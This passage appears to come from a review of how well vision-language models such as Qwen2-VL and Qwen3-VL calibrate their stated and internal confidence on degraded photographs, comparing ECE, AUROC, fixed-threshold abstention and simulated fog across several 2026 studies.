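$$\frac{0.9^{1/0.5}}{0.9^{1/0.5} + 0.1^{1/0.5}} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.99$$

This almost eliminated the ECE on clean pictures but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 at the most severe low-light level. Several image classifiers in the earlier sections had the same problem.

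Stated confidence may stay constant because it depends little on what the model has just written. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in the reasoning of Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer small model. They measured the model's confidence just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence. Confidence changed by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of cases, and it did not systematically fall. The questions were mathematical and the pictures undamaged, so this is only indirect evidence about corrupted photographs.

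### Model size, compression and a fixed threshold

A second study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), tests whether larger models do better on the same kind of food pictures and degradations. It uses three versions of Qwen2-VL, two of which store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This saves memory but makes the calculations less exact.

| Average over the conditions | 2 billion, 16-bit | 2 billion, 4-bit | 7 billion, 4-bit |
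|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a readable stated confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, internal confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

At 4-bit precision, the AUROC of internal confidence was 0.80 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Much of this gap could reflect the effect of 4-bit storage on the small model rather than the difference in size, because the small model reached 0.95 at 16-bit precision. The study did not include a 16-bit version of the large model. The small 4-bit model also often wrote only the name of the dish instead of following the requested format. Ferdous computed internal confidence over the whole reply in those cases, so some of the model's low AUROC may come from mixing two kinds of reply.

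The most informative test for practical use has a fixed threshold. For each 4-bit model, Ferdous chose the internal confidence level at which it would answer 90% of the clean pictures, then kept that threshold for the degraded ones.

| | Pictures answered | Accuracy on those | Wrong answers, as a share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, clean | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| 2 billion, strongest low light | 48% | 88% | 6% |
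| 2 billion, strongest glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| 7 billion, clean | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 billion, strongest low light | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 billion, strongest glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

Both models answered fewer pictures when the photographs were degraded, as a user would want, but the smaller model's error rate among the pictures it answered rose from 2% to 18% under glare. The larger model made no errors in 39 answers, which is encouraging, but with so few answers its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

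Internal confidence can also be unreliable on clean pictures. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) reports that a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an internal confidence of about 0.999 on all 2,000 clean pictures in a question-answering test but got only 55.6% right, so no confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Erol notes that the constant value may partly be an artifact of how he computed confidence over short answers. He also blurred 100 pictures slightly and found that this model and a much smaller one each lost 3 points of accuracy. He did not measure their confidence on the blurred pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how blur affects calibration.

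### A constant 90% can pass as calibrated

The 16-bit model in Ferdous's second study stated a confidence of about 0.9 almost every time and was right 90.4% of the time, so its stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.011. However, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56, barely better than guessing which answers were wrong. Its internal confidence had a higher ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95. Choosing between the two signals by ECE would therefore mean choosing the one that is much worse at finding errors.

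Combining all the conditions probably made the ECE look even better. In the strongest low light, this model was right only 60% of the time. If it still stated about 90% confidence, its ECE there was about 0.30, which alone would add 0.016 to an average over 19 conditions. In that case, the published 0.011 must come from pooling all the answers before computing the ECE, so that underconfidence on easy pictures cancels overconfidence on dark ones. The example below shows how this works for a model that always states 90%.

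| Invented example | Pictures | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 99% | 9 points |
| Slightly blurred | 100 | 99% | 9 points |
| Slightly compressed | 100 | 99% | 9 points |
| Very dark | 100 | 63% | 27 points |
| All four sets pooled | 400 | 90% | 0 |

The average of the four separate ECEs is 13.5 points, but the pooled ECE is zero. The AUROC is 0.5 in every row.

### The same model with 22% and 60% accuracy

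The most striking result differs between the two Ferdous studies. Both tested Qwen2-VL-2B at 16-bit precision on 100 food photographs, with low light at the same, strongest grade. Accuracy was 0.22 in the first study and 0.60 in the second.

One possible cause is how the studies scored replies. The first extracted answers only from text after the word "Answer:", so it could have missed correct replies without it. The second also accepted a bare name such as "Beignets", and warns that a stricter rule would understate accuracy.

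This explanation has not been established. The difference amounts to 38 pictures, but only about 1% of this model's replies in the second study, or roughly 19 of 1,900 across all conditions, lacked a readable confidence. Replies containing only the name of a dish were therefore too rare to account for the whole difference, unless the model replied differently in the first study. Replies that left out "Answer:" but included a confidence could account for more of it. Different random noise or different wrong options could also have contributed.

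If the first study did mark correct answers as wrong, it also understated how well internal confidence worked in low light. Both studies have the same single author, use one collection of food photographs and test about 100 pictures per condition, so their exact numbers need confirmation.

### Fog measured in meters

A larger test supports the finding that both kinds of confidence can fail on severely degraded pictures. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, used 1,000 photographs and five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters, two of which they tested on only some of the photographs. They asked each model to name an object inside a red box, with four options. Their simulated fog depends on visibility in meters. If $J$ is the brightness of an object at distance $z$, $B$ the brightness of the fog and $V$ the visibility, the camera records

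$$I = Jt + B(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

For an object 10 meters away, the share $t$ of its light that gets through is 53% when visibility is 62.5 meters, 8% at 15.6 meters and less than 1% at 7.8 meters. The team estimated the distances from the photographs, so the visibilities are approximate.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B. In the last two rows, the model had a fifth option that let it decline to answer.

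| | Clean | 62.5 m | 15.6 m | 7.8 m | 1.95 m | Plain gray picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 97% | 74% | 38% | 25% | 26% |
| Internal confidence | 100% | 99% | 91% | 82% | 81% | 82% |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | 1% | 8% | 44% | 85% | 93% | 85% |
| Chose "I don't know" | 0% | 1% | 19% | 53% | 64% | 45% |

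The model stated 90% confidence even for a plain gray picture. When told to give a low number if the picture was unclear, it still stated 96% confidence in the thickest fog. The AUROC of its internal confidence was 0.98 at 62.5 meters, 0.89 at 15.6 meters and 0.53 at 1.95 meters. Internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well when the model made few errors, but barely did so when nearly every answer was a guess.

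Not every model behaved this way. Between clean pictures and the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence fell from 95% to 61%, while its internal confidence fell only from 100% to 84%. Stated confidence was therefore the better warning for this model. SmolVLM2's internal confidence fell along with its accuracy, but was also too low on clean pictures.

Tests at the usual severity grades would have missed these failures. Fauzan and Surya estimate that the strongest fog in ImageNet-C corresponds to a visibility of about 55 meters, and Qwen3-VL-2B still answered 97% of questions correctly at that grade. The same grade reduced an ordinary ImageNet classifier to 51% accuracy in an earlier study, but that classifier had to choose among 1,000 categories instead of four. A standard grade may therefore be too mild to test calibration when the question is easy.

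Giving the models a way to decline worked better than asking them for a number, but the wording mattered. Four of the five models chose the option that named the unclear image at rates that closely tracked their loss of accuracy. The fifth, SmolVLM2, chose it for 96% of the clean pictures, so the option is useless for that model. With yes-or-no questions such as "Is the object inside the red box a dog?", the other four models hardly ever declined. In thick fog they nearly always answered "No", with an internal confidence of at least 92%.
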